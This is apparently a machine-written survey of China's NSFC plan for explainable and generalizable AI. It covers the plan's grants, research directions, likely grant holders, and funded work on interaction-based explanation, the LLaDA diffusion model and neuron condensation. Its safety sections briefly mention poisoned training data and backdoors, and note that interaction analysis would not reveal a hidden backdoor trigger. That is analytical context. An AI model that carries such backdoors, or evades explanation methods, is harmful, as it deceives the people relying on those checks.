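# Projects and institutions funded under China's NSFC plan for explainable and generalizable AI

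## What the plan pays for: its aims, grants and yearly calls

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the state body that funds most of the country's investigator-led basic research. In one of its funding formats, the Major Research Plan, NSFC gives separate grants to teams in different disciplines and steers their work towards a shared set of scientific questions. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) lists seventeen such plans with calls in 2026, on subjects from battery chemistry to spacecraft entering planetary atmospheres.

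Since 2022, NSFC has run a Major Research Plan on Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Methods ("the plan"). Each year NSFC issues a project guide that lists the research directions open to applicants and the number and size of grants it intends to award. Applicants choose a direction and write their own title, goals, methods and budget.

### Aims

NSFC gave its reasons in the first guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022). Deep learning had brought important breakthroughs, but its models were hard to explain, broke down on adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error), consumed a great deal of data and computing power, and rested on thin theory. NSFC wanted to fuse rules with learning, get past the "black-box algorithm", and arrive at general methods that work across speech, images and video. It set three core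 questions, which have stayed the same in every guide since:

- **The principles of deep learning.** How does a network's behaviour depend on its hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training? NSFC asks for approximation theory (which functions a network can represent, and how closely), for analysis of generalization error (how far performance drops on new data), and for proofs that training algorithms converge.
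- **New methods that combine rules with learning.** These should be accurate, explainable and general, and should not need large amounts of labelled data. Databases and platforms for training models belong here too.
- **Applications in science.** NSFC wants new physical models and algorithms, open-source scientific databases, and demonstrations on hard scientific problems.

The second question draws on an idea already current in Chinese AI research. Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards third-generation AI"), argued that symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, and neural networks each imitate only one side of the human mind. They saw combining the two as the only way to build AI that is both explainable and robust.

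The plan also has the strategic aim of supporting China's position in international competition over science and technology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated two of the guides, describing this position as "leading" in NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023) and "dominant" in NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025). The difference seems to reflect a translator's choice rather than a tougher policy, since the Chinese phrase is identical in 2022, 2024 and 2026.

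"Explainable" has a wider meaning in the plan than in most English-language work on AI safety, where it usually refers to inspecting a trained network to find out why it produced an output. The plan also uses it for mathematical theory of why networks train and generalize, and for models built around physical laws, whose terms a scientist can read. One project in the 2025 guide is to find formulas "with clear physical meanings" that link the composition and processing of a metal to its strength. No direction in the five guides is wholly about how trained networks work internally, but directions on theory include some work on this. The 2025 guide, for example, covers the mechanisms behind chain-of-thought reasoning (where a model writes out intermediate steps) and in-context learning (where it picks up a task from examples in the prompt).

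"Generalizable" is also a loose translation. The Chinese word, 可通用, is closer to "usable for general purposes", and CSET's translators note that it shares its root with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence.

### Who runs it

NSFC's Department of Interdisciplinary Sciences administers the plan. An Expert Steering Group and a Management Work Group organize a yearly meeting, which every principal investigator (the researcher who applied for the grant and is responsible for it) must attend.

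None of NSFC's guides name the chair or members of the steering group. Weinan E, a Peking University mathematician and a leading promoter of AI in science, would be a natural candidate for chair, but it is unconfirmed whether he holds the post. Peking University's *E Weinan (Honorary Dean)* lists his posts, including director of the university's International Machine Learning Research Center and head of the academic committee of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but does not list one with the plan.

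When a Major Research Plan ends, its steering group has to report on it. *基金委生命科学部召开重大研究计划结束自评估会议* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes the closing meeting of two biology plans in October 2026. Each steering group delivered a summary, a report on results and a strategic study, and a panel of experts assessed them. The AI plan will not reach this stage soon, because grants from its 2026 call run until the end of 2029.

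### Grants and applicants

The plan has three types of grant. A cultivation project ("fostered project" in CSET's 2023 translation) is the smallest and covers three years of exploratory work on a new topic. A key support project is for a team that already has results to build on, and since 2023 NSFC has also asked that these projects have an existing base in industry and among users. Integration projects, which NSFC first offered in 2025, are the largest and bring several institutions together on one application or system, such as a new model architecture or a class of structural materials.

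The rules on applicants have hardly changed. The principal investigator needs experience of basic research projects and a senior professional title. Postdoctoral researchers, students and anyone without a post at a host institution cannot apply. A host institution is a university, institute or other organization registered with NSFC to receive and administer its grants. Cultivation and key support projects may have up to two partner institutions. Integration projects may have up to four, with no more than nine main participants in all.

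The table shows what NSFC planned each year. The remaining guides are *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* (2024) and *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026). Sums are per project, in yuan, and cover only direct costs (equipment, running expenses and labour). The last column is the number of grants multiplied by their size.

| Guide | Cultivation | Key support | Integration | Intended total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
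| 2022 | 20–25 of about 0.8m, 3 years | 6–8 of about 3m, 4 years | none | 34–44m |
| 2023 | 25–30 of about 0.8m, 3 years | 6–8 of about 3m, 4 years | none | 38–48m |
| 2024 | about 25 of up to 0.8m, 3 years | about 6 of about 3m, 4 years | none | up to 38m |
| 2025 | about 15 of about 0.4m, 3 years | about 6 of about 3m, 4 years | about 3 of 8–12m, 4 years | 48–60m |
| 2026 | none | about 5 of about 2m, 3 years | about 4 of 3–5m, 3 years | 22–30m |

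Over five years, the planned funding adds up to roughly 120 to 135 grants and 180 to 220 million yuan, or 25 to 31 million US dollars at the rate CSET used in 2025. The actual number and size of the grants may have differed.

In 2025, NSFC shifted money from many small grants to a few large ones by halving the cultivation grant and putting more than half of the budget into three integration projects. In 2026 it dropped the cultivation projects and cut the other grants. Key support fell only slightly per year, from 0.75 million yuan to about 0.67 million (2 million over three years), and other Major Research Plans on NYU Shanghai's list pay about 0.7 million. Annual funding for integration projects fell more, from 2–3 million yuan to 1–1.7 million, while the one integration project in a plan on surface science gets 3.75 million.

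NSFC did not lower its requirements to match the funding. The pathology project in the 2026 guide, funded at 3 to 5 million yuan, must gather data on 500,000 patients from at least 100 centres, train a model of at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and validate the results in at least 100 medical institutions. The aero-engine project must build working prototypes of at least three engines with different levels of thrust. Grants of 700,000 dollars or less seem too small to pay for either project from scratch, so the winners will presumably be teams that already have most of the data, computers or engines they need.

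The plan is also small next to a national programme with a confusingly similar name, "New Generation Artificial Intelligence". The Ministry of Science and Technology set aside 560 million yuan for that programme's 2020 call alone, according to its *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*. This is at least two and a half times what NSFC intended for all five of its plan's calls. The ministry's programme is still running, and its first call for 2027 came out on 27 November 2026, according to ScienceNet's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项项目申报指南发布* (2026). Many Chinese AI papers acknowledge funding from one or the other, and the Chinese names differ by only one character, with 下一代 ("next generation") for the plan and 新一代 ("new generation") for the ministry's programme.

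A newer programme, on the mathematical and physical foundations of AI, is closer to the plan in subject and overlaps with its first core question. NSFC opened the call for it on 10 November 2026, along with calls for four other key research and development programmes (ScienceNet, *基金委发布5个重点专项2026年度项目申报指南*, 2026). In August, E had told an interviewer that AI had pushed mathematics to the margins, and that he was promoting a major project on these same foundations to change that (Shen, *鄂维南院士：AI时代，科研体系该怎么建？*, 2026).

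### What the calls ask for

The next table assigns each of the 77 directions in the five guides to one column, based on the problem applicants have to solve, not the technique they use. Solving differential equations, designing engineering shapes and building scientific databases count as science. A general AI tool that applicants only test on scientific tasks counts as a method, and so does the "open" direction of 2024, which had no set subject.

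| Guide | Theory of deep learning | General methods, models and data | Safety, security and privacy | Science, medicine and engineering | All | Share of science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 42% |
| 2023 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 44% |
| 2024 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| 2025 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 41% |
| 2026 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 64% |

The share of directions in AI for science, the use of machine learning on problems in physics, chemistry, biology, medicine or engineering, thus rose from about two fifths to almost two thirds, with a dip in 2024. The dip is partly due to how directions are counted, since one direction that year covered catalysis, carbon neutrality, electrochemistry, biomedical imaging, automated organic synthesis and protein engineering, any of which could have been a separate direction. The jump in 2026 is partly due to the end of cultivation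 projects, which had covered most of the theory. But the trend also appears among key support projects alone, where science had three of six directions in 2022, four of eight in 2023, two of eight in 2024, five of nine in 2025 and five of seven in 2026. Counting more strictly, with differential equations classed as methods, would lower the figures for the first three years and make the rise steeper.

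The five scientific directions for key support in 2026 are generative models that obey physical laws exactly, imaging at extreme scales (from chip features to deep space), quantum many-body calculations, the design of stellarators, and biological components that survive industrial conditions. Stellarators are fusion devices that hold hot plasma in place with twisted magnetic coils, and NSFC wants an open database of at least 100,000 designs from which models can learn to propose new ones. The biological project needs at least 10 billion sequences and must deliver three or more working components from no more than 100 experimental samples. University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) highlighted fusion and biomanufacturing in a recent NSFC call, and described the individual sums as relatively modest but the effort as systematic. NSFC and the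 science ministry also launched a separate initiative called Artificial Intelligence for Science, which Amanda Lee reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

The theory directions have changed more in subject than in number. In 2022 NSFC asked about the approximation properties of standard networks and their loss landscape, which is how the training error varies with a network's parameters. By 2024 it had added a direction on large models, which covered scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with size, data and computing power) and whether models can reason over longer problems than those they were trained on. The only theory project in 2026 is an integration project. Its researchers must explain scaling laws and sudden spikes in training error, check the explanations on models of at least a billion parameters, and then use them to design an architecture that outperforms the standard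 transformer, the network design behind most language models.

### Safety in the calls

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and the directions that use it focus mainly on security. The broadest was a cultivation direction in the 2022 guide on "safe and reliable" AI. It covered privacy, robustness against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model), as well as reliable learning from noisy or unfamiliar data and robust decisions based on causes. The guide also had a key support direction on privacy, whose goals included ways to publish data that satisfy the anonymization rules in China's Personal Information Protection Law and reduce a model's accuracy by no more than 1%.

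In 2023 the subject narrowed to privacy-preserving machine learning, with tools such as fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. Attacks and defences remained as one item within it. The 2024 guide had a cultivation direction on AI security that repeated most of this and added methods for evaluating and rating the fairness and reliability of data and models, including large models.

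After that the separate direction disappeared. NSFC cut the cultivation directions from eleven to five in 2025, and graph neural networks and quantum machine learning lost theirs too, so the change need not mean that it lost interest in safety. The remaining safety topics are spread across other projects. The 2025 guide mentions detecting unfamiliar inputs as a theory topic, and includes work on making AI reasoning more reliable by combining it with formal logic. In 2026 the closest equivalent to a safety direction is part of an integration project on world models, which predict how a physical scene will develop. The team must study how to estimate uncertainty, plan within limits on risk and make safe decisions, and then build a prototype that succeeds at least 85% of the time on three or more kinds of task, such as handling objects and navigating.

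All of this concerns attackers, leaks, unreliable data or physical accidents. None of the 77 directions covers whether an AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend, or how people could keep control of one that did. Researchers write their own proposals, so they could still take up such questions under a broader heading.

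## Which universities and institutes hold grants

There appears to be no public list of the plan's grant holders, so finding them requires searching university notices, researchers' web pages and the acknowledgments in papers. Based on these sources, Hao Sun at Renmin University of China in Beijing probably holds a grant from the plan, and a grant involving Zhi-Qin John Xu at Shanghai Jiao Tong University may also be from it. Neither is confirmed, because the sources give each grant's number but not the name of the plan.

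The table also includes Shisheng Sun of Northwest University in Xi'an. His grant looks very similar to Hao Sun's but probably comes from a different plan. The sources give no project title for any of the three.

| Researcher | Host institution | Grant number | Type and sum | Year of award | From this plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Sun (leads the project) | Renmin University of China | 92270118 | Cultivation, 800,000 yuan | Probably 2022 | Probably |
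| Zhi-Qin John Xu (role unknown) | Unknown; Xu works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 92270001 | Unknown | Probably 2022 | Possibly |
| Shisheng Sun (leads the project) | Northwest University | 92578129 | Cultivation, 800,000 yuan | 2025 | Probably not |

### How to trace an award

The best evidence that an institution holds a grant would be a notice from that institution naming the plan, the principal investigator and the project. But many university notices about the plan are only invitations to apply. In 2024, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU) both circulated the plan's call to their staff. This shows that they wanted to compete for grants, but not that they won any.

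Researchers' own lists of projects are the next best source. Chinese academics often mark the projects they lead with 主持 ("lead"), which separates principal investigators from other participants. The lists vary a lot in detail. Hao Sun's has grant numbers and amounts but no titles for his public grants, while Xu's has titles and dates but no grant numbers. The lists can also be selective or out of date.

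The third source is a paper's funding statement, which lists the grants that supported the work. Authors usually give each grant's number, so these statements are easy to search. They often leave out the programme's name and the project leader, so a number found this way still has to be matched to a plan.

A paper's topic is weak evidence of who holds a grant. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about how a network's ability to generalize changes during training. This is very close to the plan's first core question, but that alone does not show who funded the work. The authors' employers don't identify the grant holder either, because a grant has only one host and the authors work at three organizations (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory).

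### The case for Hao Sun

Renmin University of China lists grant 92270118 among the projects Sun leads. It describes the grant as a cultivation project in an NSFC Major Research Plan, with 800,000 yuan in direct costs, but does not name the plan.

The sum matches what NSFC's 2022 guide offered for a cultivation project, but this is weak evidence because other plans pay the same. The notice from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics also covered a plan on high-efficiency flight, which in 2024 offered the same terms as the AI plan for cultivation and key support projects.

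Sun's research is a better reason to connect him with the AI plan. He works on AI for science, particularly on building existing scientific knowledge into models and using models to discover new knowledge. This fits both the plan's interest in science and its aim of combining rules with learning. However, he has also worked on sensors that monitor the condition of buildings, so his funding might also have come from an engineering plan. The AI plan is the most likely source, but confirming this would require a page that gives both the grant number and the plan's name.

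### What the grant numbers show

The third digit of an eight-digit NSFC grant number seems to be the last digit of the award year. Shisheng Sun's grant, 92578129, has 5 as its third digit, and Northwest University's *Research Projects* gives its approval date as 16 October 2025. If Hao Sun's and Xu's numbers follow the same rule, both grants date from 2022, the year of the plan's first call.

Both cultivation grant numbers start with 92, which suggests that these digits mark Major Research Plans. The fourth and fifth digits might then identify the individual plan. If 70 stands for the AI plan, its award numbers from 2022 to 2025 would begin with 92270, 92370, 92470 and 92570.

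That grant numbers beginning with 92270 belong to this plan is still a guess. The two grants found with that prefix both involve AI researchers, which is encouraging, but a search of AI papers and AI researchers' pages would find AI researchers whatever the prefix meant. A page that gives a grant number and names the plan would test the guess, ideally with one such page for each year in case NSFC has changed its codes.

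Shisheng Sun's grant almost certainly belongs to another plan, though it resembles the AI plan's awards. It is a three-year cultivation project in a Major Research Plan, worth 800,000 yuan. But it dates from 2025, when NSFC had cut the AI plan's cultivation grants to about 400,000 yuan, and the fourth and fifth digits of its grant number are 78 instead of 70. The first four digits, 9257 in this case, are not enough to tell plans apart.

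### Zhi-Qin John Xu and the problem of shared credit

Xu studies why neural networks learn as they do. His page at Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists four public grants, three from NSFC and one from the Ministry of Science and Technology. The NSFC grants come from its fund for young scientists, its General Program and its program for excellent young scientists. None of these is part of the plan, so the page does not show that the plan funds his work on deep learning.

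The ministry's grant is for a project called "Approximation and Generalization Theory of Deep Learning". Approximation and generalization are both topics in the plan's first core question, so a project whose title closely matches the plan's wording can have a different funder.

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning or Memorizing* (2024), a paper from Xu's group, attributes NSFC grant 92270001 to "Z. X." in its funding statement, but this grant is not on Xu's page. The next table compares the seven grants in the statement with his list. He gives no grant numbers, so the table matches them by funder and date.

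| Grant in the funding statement | Credited to | Probable match on Xu's page |
|---|---|---|
| National Key R&D Program, 2022YFA1008200 | Nobody in particular | Ministry grant for young scientists, December 2022 to November 2027 |
| NSFC, 92270001 | Z. X. | None |
| NSFC, 12371511 | Z. X. | General Program, 2024 to 2027 |
| NSFC, 12422119 | Z. X. | Excellent young scientists, 2025 to 2027 |
| NSFC, 12101402 | Y. Z. | None |
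| Lingang Laboratory, LG-QS-202202-08 | Y. Z. | None |
| Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Major Project, 2021SHZDZX0102 | Z. X. and Y. Z. | None |

Xu may have left out 92270001 because his list is only a selection, or because he is a participant in a project that someone else leads. In the second case, the host could be another university, since the plan allows partner institutions. The grant also might not be an ordinary cultivation project, since its number ends in 001, while the two known cultivation grants end in 118 and 129.

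The table also gives little indication of what a particular grant paid for. The paper dates from May 2024. If 12422119 is Xu's grant for excellent young scientists, it started in January 2025, so the authors presumably added it to a later version, after doing most of the research.

The paper also does not specify how much each grant contributed. It acknowledges seven grants, several computing facilities and a university centre. If each funder counted the paper once for every grant named, it would appear seven times. Even if a paper names a confirmed grant from the plan, that shows only that the plan helped to support the work, not that the work depended on it.

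Hao Sun lists eight Chinese grants and contracts worth about 6.5 million yuan in total, including two contracts with Huawei and 3 million yuan from a national talent programme. The cultivation project makes up about an eighth of the total. He also lists several American grants from his time at Northeastern University in the United States.

### Are the grants concentrated in a few places?

It is too early to say which universities and institutes hold most of the grants. NSFC planned to award between 112 and 126 grants from 2022 to 2025, and the table lists only two possible awards, far too few to show a pattern. Tsinghua University, Peking University, the University of Science and Technology of China and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are all missing from it. All four are major centres of AI research, so it would be surprising if none of them had won a grant.

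Researchers who publish in English and post their grants online are also much easier to find. Sun and Xu do both, and each has worked at an American university (Xu as a postdoctoral researcher at New York University). A hospital team or a group of engine designers that publishes mainly in Chinese could hold a larger grant and be much harder to find. Even a longer list compiled from the same kinds of sources would therefore tend to overstate the share of grants held by universities with strong machine-learning groups.

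Counting grants would also give a different result from counting money. NSFC intended to spend 24 to 36 million yuan on the three integration projects of 2025, enough to fund 30 to 45 cultivation projects at the original rate of 800,000 yuan each. A university that leads one integration project could receive more than a university with ten cultivation grants. But an integration project can involve up to five institutions, so crediting the whole sum to the lead institution would exaggerate its share.

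These large projects are also hard to trace through papers so far. Grants from the 2025 call probably started in January 2026, so there has been little time to publish results. Those from the 2026 call will not start until 1 January 2027.

Hong Kong Baptist University told its staff to apply through its mainland research institute in Shenzhen. A count by host institution would therefore place a successful project in Shenzhen, even if its principal investigator worked mainly in Hong Kong.

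A fuller list of grant holders may be quicker to compile from the plan's yearly meeting than by searching for one grant at a time. Every principal investigator has to attend, so a published programme with names and project titles would identify many of the holders.

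## Funded research on neural networks and language models

Three research groups credit grants that may come from the plan for papers on neural networks. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University studies how to explain a network's output, and Ren and colleagues in that group credit grant 92370115. Chongxuan Li's group at Renmin University of China builds language models that don't write from left to right. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2025) credits grant 92470118. Zhi-Qin John Xu's group credits grant 92270001.

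Zhang's and Li's funding statements don't name the plan either, but their grant numbers begin with 92370 and 92470. If 70 is the plan's code, its awards from 2023 and 2024 would begin with those digits.

### Explaining an output by its interactions

Zhang's group wants to know whether a short list of simple patterns can reproduce what a network does with a given input. The patterns are "interactions", groups of input variables (such as words, or patches of an image) that have an effect together beyond what they have separately. To find them, the researchers hide some of the variables, for example by replacing words with a neutral placeholder, and record how the network's score changes. If v(T) is the score when only the variables in T are visible, the effect of a group S is

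I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The formula comes from game theory, and it removes from a group's score whatever its smaller subgroups already account for.

Suppose a language model is given "hot dog", and the score measures how strongly it predicts "mustard" as the next word. In this invented example, the score is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "hot" visible, 0.1 with only "dog" visible, and 2.0 with both visible. The interaction between the words is then 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7, so most of the score comes from the phrase rather than from either word alone.

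The effects add up to the original score (0.2 + 0.1 + 1.7 = 2.0). This is true for any function, so an exact match is not evidence about the network. With ten variables, there are 1,024 scores and 1,024 effects, and the formula converts one list into the other. The interesting claim is that almost all of the effects are close to zero.

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested this on image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes, and language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The test on language models went as follows:

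1. They took 100 sentences and picked ten words or phrases in each.
2. They ran the model on all 1,024 versions of each sentence, with different words hidden, and recorded how strongly it favoured a particular next token (a word or piece of a word).
3. They looked for the smallest set of effects that matched every score within a narrow tolerance. As well as the "AND" interactions described above, they allowed "OR" interactions, which apply when at least one variable in the group is visible.

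Across the networks, an average of 10 to 79 effects per input were large enough to matter. The 100 largest effects reproduced the scores with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. The number of effects stayed fairly stable as models grew.

Replacing 1,024 scores with 100 effects is a real simplification, but a smaller one than the paper's comparison with 2,048 possible effects implies. Allowing OR interactions doubles the number of possible effects without adding any scores to explain. The fitting procedure is also designed to favour short lists of effects.

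The paper also gives a mathematical reason for the short lists. If the average score rises without sudden jumps as more variables become visible, the number of large effects is limited. But the limit depends on how far positive and negative effects cancel out, which Zhang and colleagues measured in experiments instead of deriving.

Another experiment tested whether interactions carry over from one network to another. The researchers trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset and compared their interactions. The copies shared over 70% of the total effect for single patches, but only about a third for groups of six patches. Overall, they shared 43% of the positive effects and 32% of the negative ones.

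Ren and colleagues had already proposed an explanation for why small groups are more reliable. The effect of a group of k variables combines 2^k scores, so random noise in the scores builds up quickly as groups get larger. If training gradually reduces the noise in a network, small groups should emerge first and large ones later, when the network starts to overfit (to learn quirks of its training data). Their theoretical curves closely matched the measured ones in networks for images, text and 3D shapes. However, they chose the noise level at each stage to give the best match and used the finished network to determine which interactions would be learned, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made before training would be.

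Later work from the group applied the method to fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on examples of a task. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It counts an interaction as reliable if a second, different model shares it. In roughly the first 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the models mostly lost unreliable interactions. After that they mainly gained new unreliable ones, while the gap between training and test error grew. The paper suggests using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. One weakness of its reliability test is that two models can share a mistake.

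Does a list of interactions amount to an explanation? For a single input, it does predict what the network will do if someone hides some of the words, which is more than a highlighted word or a heat map offers. It has several limits, though:

- **Meaning.** The groups need not correspond to ideas that people would recognize. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), also from Zhang's group, concedes that no theory guarantees a fit with human concepts.
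- **Stability.** Small amounts of noise in the output can greatly change the effects of large groups, according to *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023). The researchers therefore try to remove the noise first.
- **Cost.** Each extra variable doubles the number of runs. An image cut into 25 patches would need about 34 million, so in one experiment Zhang and colleagues merged the patches into 13. Approximate methods exist, but an exact analysis of a long prompt is out of the question.
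- **Mechanism.** The method treats the network as a whole and does not show which internal parts produce an interaction.

The most serious limit for safety is that the analysis covers only one input and its partly hidden versions. If an attacker has planted a backdoor triggered by a particular word that isn't in the input, the list of interactions won't reveal it.

### LLaDA: writing by filling in blanks

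Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, each based on the ones before it. Li's group built LLaDA to test whether the abilities of these models depend on writing in that order. LLaDA is a diffusion model that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds.

In training, the researchers pick a random number t between 0 and 1 for each text and hide each token with probability t. The model, a transformer, sees the remaining tokens on both sides of every blank and guesses all the hidden ones at once. Training minimizes

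L = −E[ (1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | the partly hidden text) ],

where the sum covers the hidden tokens xᵢ and E is the average over texts, values of t and choices of what to hide. Dividing by t makes up for texts with few blanks. It also makes L an upper bound on the quantity that autoregressive models minimize directly, the negative log-likelihood of the text. Earlier masked models such as BERT always hid the same share of tokens. Varying the share is what allows LLaDA to write a whole text from nothing.

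LLaDA starts with a reply made entirely of blanks. In each round, it predicts every missing token, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and blanks out the rest for the next round. More rounds produce better text but take longer. LLaDA also can't use the standard method of storing earlier computations for reuse, so filling in many blanks at once doesn't necessarily make it faster.

The main model has 8 billion parameters. Nie and colleagues trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens, which took 130,000 hours on H800 chips, and then on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and replies. Even at one US dollar an hour, the chip time alone would have cost more than a cultivation grant from the 2024 call, so if the grant was of that type, someone else must have paid for much of the work. Nie and colleagues also credit a research fund from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company where several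 authors were interns or employees.

The table compares LLaDA, before its training on prompts and replies, with two autoregressive models of similar size, Meta's LLaMA3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The scores are percentages. The team tested LLaDA and LLaMA3 in the same way but took Qwen2.5's scores from an earlier publication.

| | LLaDA 8B | LLaMA3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 15 trillion | 18 trillion |
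| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.7 | 53.1 | 85.4 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38.2 | 47.4 | 74.9 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 72.5 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 70.5 | 51.7 | Not given |

LLaDA beat LLaMA3 on eight of the 15 tests and lost on seven, with its biggest leads in mathematics and Chinese. The team suspects that differences in training data explain LLaDA's strengths and weaknesses, so these results are weak evidence about which method of generating text is better. In a fairer experiment, the team trained LLaDA and autoregressive models on the same data and compared them at equal amounts of computation. LLaDA roughly matched the autoregressive models across six tasks. The comparison did not extend to the full 8-billion-parameter training run because the team lacked the resources to train an equally large autoregressive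 model.

LLaDA's most distinctive result concerns the "reversal curse", the tendency of autoregressive models to recall a fact in one direction but not the other. The team gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the next or previous line, using 496 pairs of lines. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 83% of the next lines but only 34% of the previous ones. LLaDA got 49% and 42%, a much smaller gap, but mainly because it did worse on next lines. Its lead on previous lines over a small Qwen2.5 model, which got 38%, amounts to about 22 pairs and may be partly due to chance.

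*LLaDA-V* (2025) extended the approach to images, and *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled it up to 100 billion parameters. Most of that paper's authors are at Ant Group, with Li among the few from Renmin, so the work has moved largely into industry. A survey, *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), calls diffusion models a viable alternative to autoregressive ones, though for LLaDA it relies on the original team's results. Those results compare LLaDA with models from 2024 and don't show how diffusion models would perform against the best models of late 2026.

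LLaDA is a new general method of the kind the plan calls for, but it does not combine rules with learning, and its outputs are no easier to explain than those of other language models.

### Condensation: when neurons behave alike

Large networks often have enough parameters to memorize their training data, yet many still do well on new data. Xu's group thinks part of the reason is condensation, in which neurons in the same layer form a few groups with similar outputs during training. For example, if two neurons of the common ReLU type, which output zero unless their weighted input is positive, weight their inputs in the same proportions, one neuron could replace both. A network with hundreds of neurons per layer can therefore act like a much smaller one.

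Whether this happens depends heavily on the size of the initial random weights. Researchers usually draw these weights with a standard deviation of 1/m^γ, where m is the layer's width. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 shrinks the typical starting weight from about 0.03 to 0.004. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) calls for software to offer γ as a standard setting. The plan's first core question is about hyperparameters such as γ.

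The group's paper crediting grant 92270001 tested what this means for reasoning. The researchers defined four simple functions based on addition and subtraction, which can be combined in 16 ordered pairs. They trained small transformers on 14 of the pairs and held out the two that combine functions 3 and 4. As they made the starting weights smaller, the results went through four stages:

1. The network memorized its training examples and failed on everything else.
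2. It could apply the 14 familiar pairs to new numbers, but not the two unfamiliar pairs.
3. It still failed on the unfamiliar pairs, but now treated both orders of functions 3 and 4 alike.
4. It solved all 16 pairs, which suggests that it had learned the four functions themselves.

Condensation and reasoning increased together in the experiment. Xu and colleagues argue that a condensed network tends to fit the data in the simplest way, and four functions are simpler than a long list of answers. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show that condensation improves reasoning, since smaller starting weights might cause both separately. Smaller starting weights also slow training, so this fix takes a lot of extra computing time.

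The group later found another way to produce the same result. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with large weights and added weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks a network's weights during training. In a small network with 200 neurons, training error was lowest after 447 passes through the data, when the neurons still pointed in many directions. The weights then shrank until about pass 16,000, and the neurons settled into tight groups only after that. A transformer trained with weight decay did much better on the two held-out pairs than one trained without it.

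Two different methods gave similar results, which makes a link between condensation and reasoning more credible. But the mathematical analysis covers only two-layer networks that take a single number as input, and according to the paper, there is still no matching theory for transformers. In some experiments the neurons also formed more groups than the target function needed.

Xu has a General Program grant specifically for condensation, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Zhi-Qin John Xu*. Grant 92270001 was therefore not the only support for this research.

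### Robustness and safety

*可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* still puts poor robustness first among the problems to be solved, but none of the grants found so far clearly supports work on defending models against adversarial examples.

The closest connection is in Zhang's research, where Ren and colleagues cite a proof that interactions among many variables are less stable than those among few when random noise disturbs the input or the network. A network that relies on interactions among few variables should therefore be more stable under such noise. But attackers search for the change that does the most damage, and a network that withstands random noise can still fail badly against them.

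Nie and colleagues acknowledge that LLaDA, like other language models, could produce harmful or biased text. They did not train the 8-billion-parameter version with reinforcement learning from human preferences, which they consider crucial for making it behave as people want.

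## Funded research on science, medicine and engineering

The best-documented scientific project that may have received funding from the plan is DeepFlame, open-source software for simulating flames. Zhi X. Chen of Peking University started it, and two papers from his group acknowledge grant 92270203. DeepModeling, the open-source community that hosts the code, says in its project account, *DeepFlame*, that Zhi-Qin John Xu, a Shanghai researcher who studies condensation in neural networks, helped with the AI models.

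As with the grants for neural networks, the funding statements list this number without naming the plan. Its last three digits, 203, are well above those of the two known cultivation grants, so it might belong to a separate series for the larger key support projects, though this is a guess based on very few grant numbers.

The grant can't have paid for DeepFlame's initial development. The code became public in June 2022, and grants from that year's call probably started in January 2023. The first paper on the software, *DeepFlame* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2022), credits a different NSFC grant. If 92270203 does come from the plan, it helped extend existing software.

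Medicine and materials science were prominent in NSFC's 2023 and 2025 guides. Teams in those fields probably hold grants too, but their projects have not yet been traced.

### Why chemistry dominates the cost of a flame

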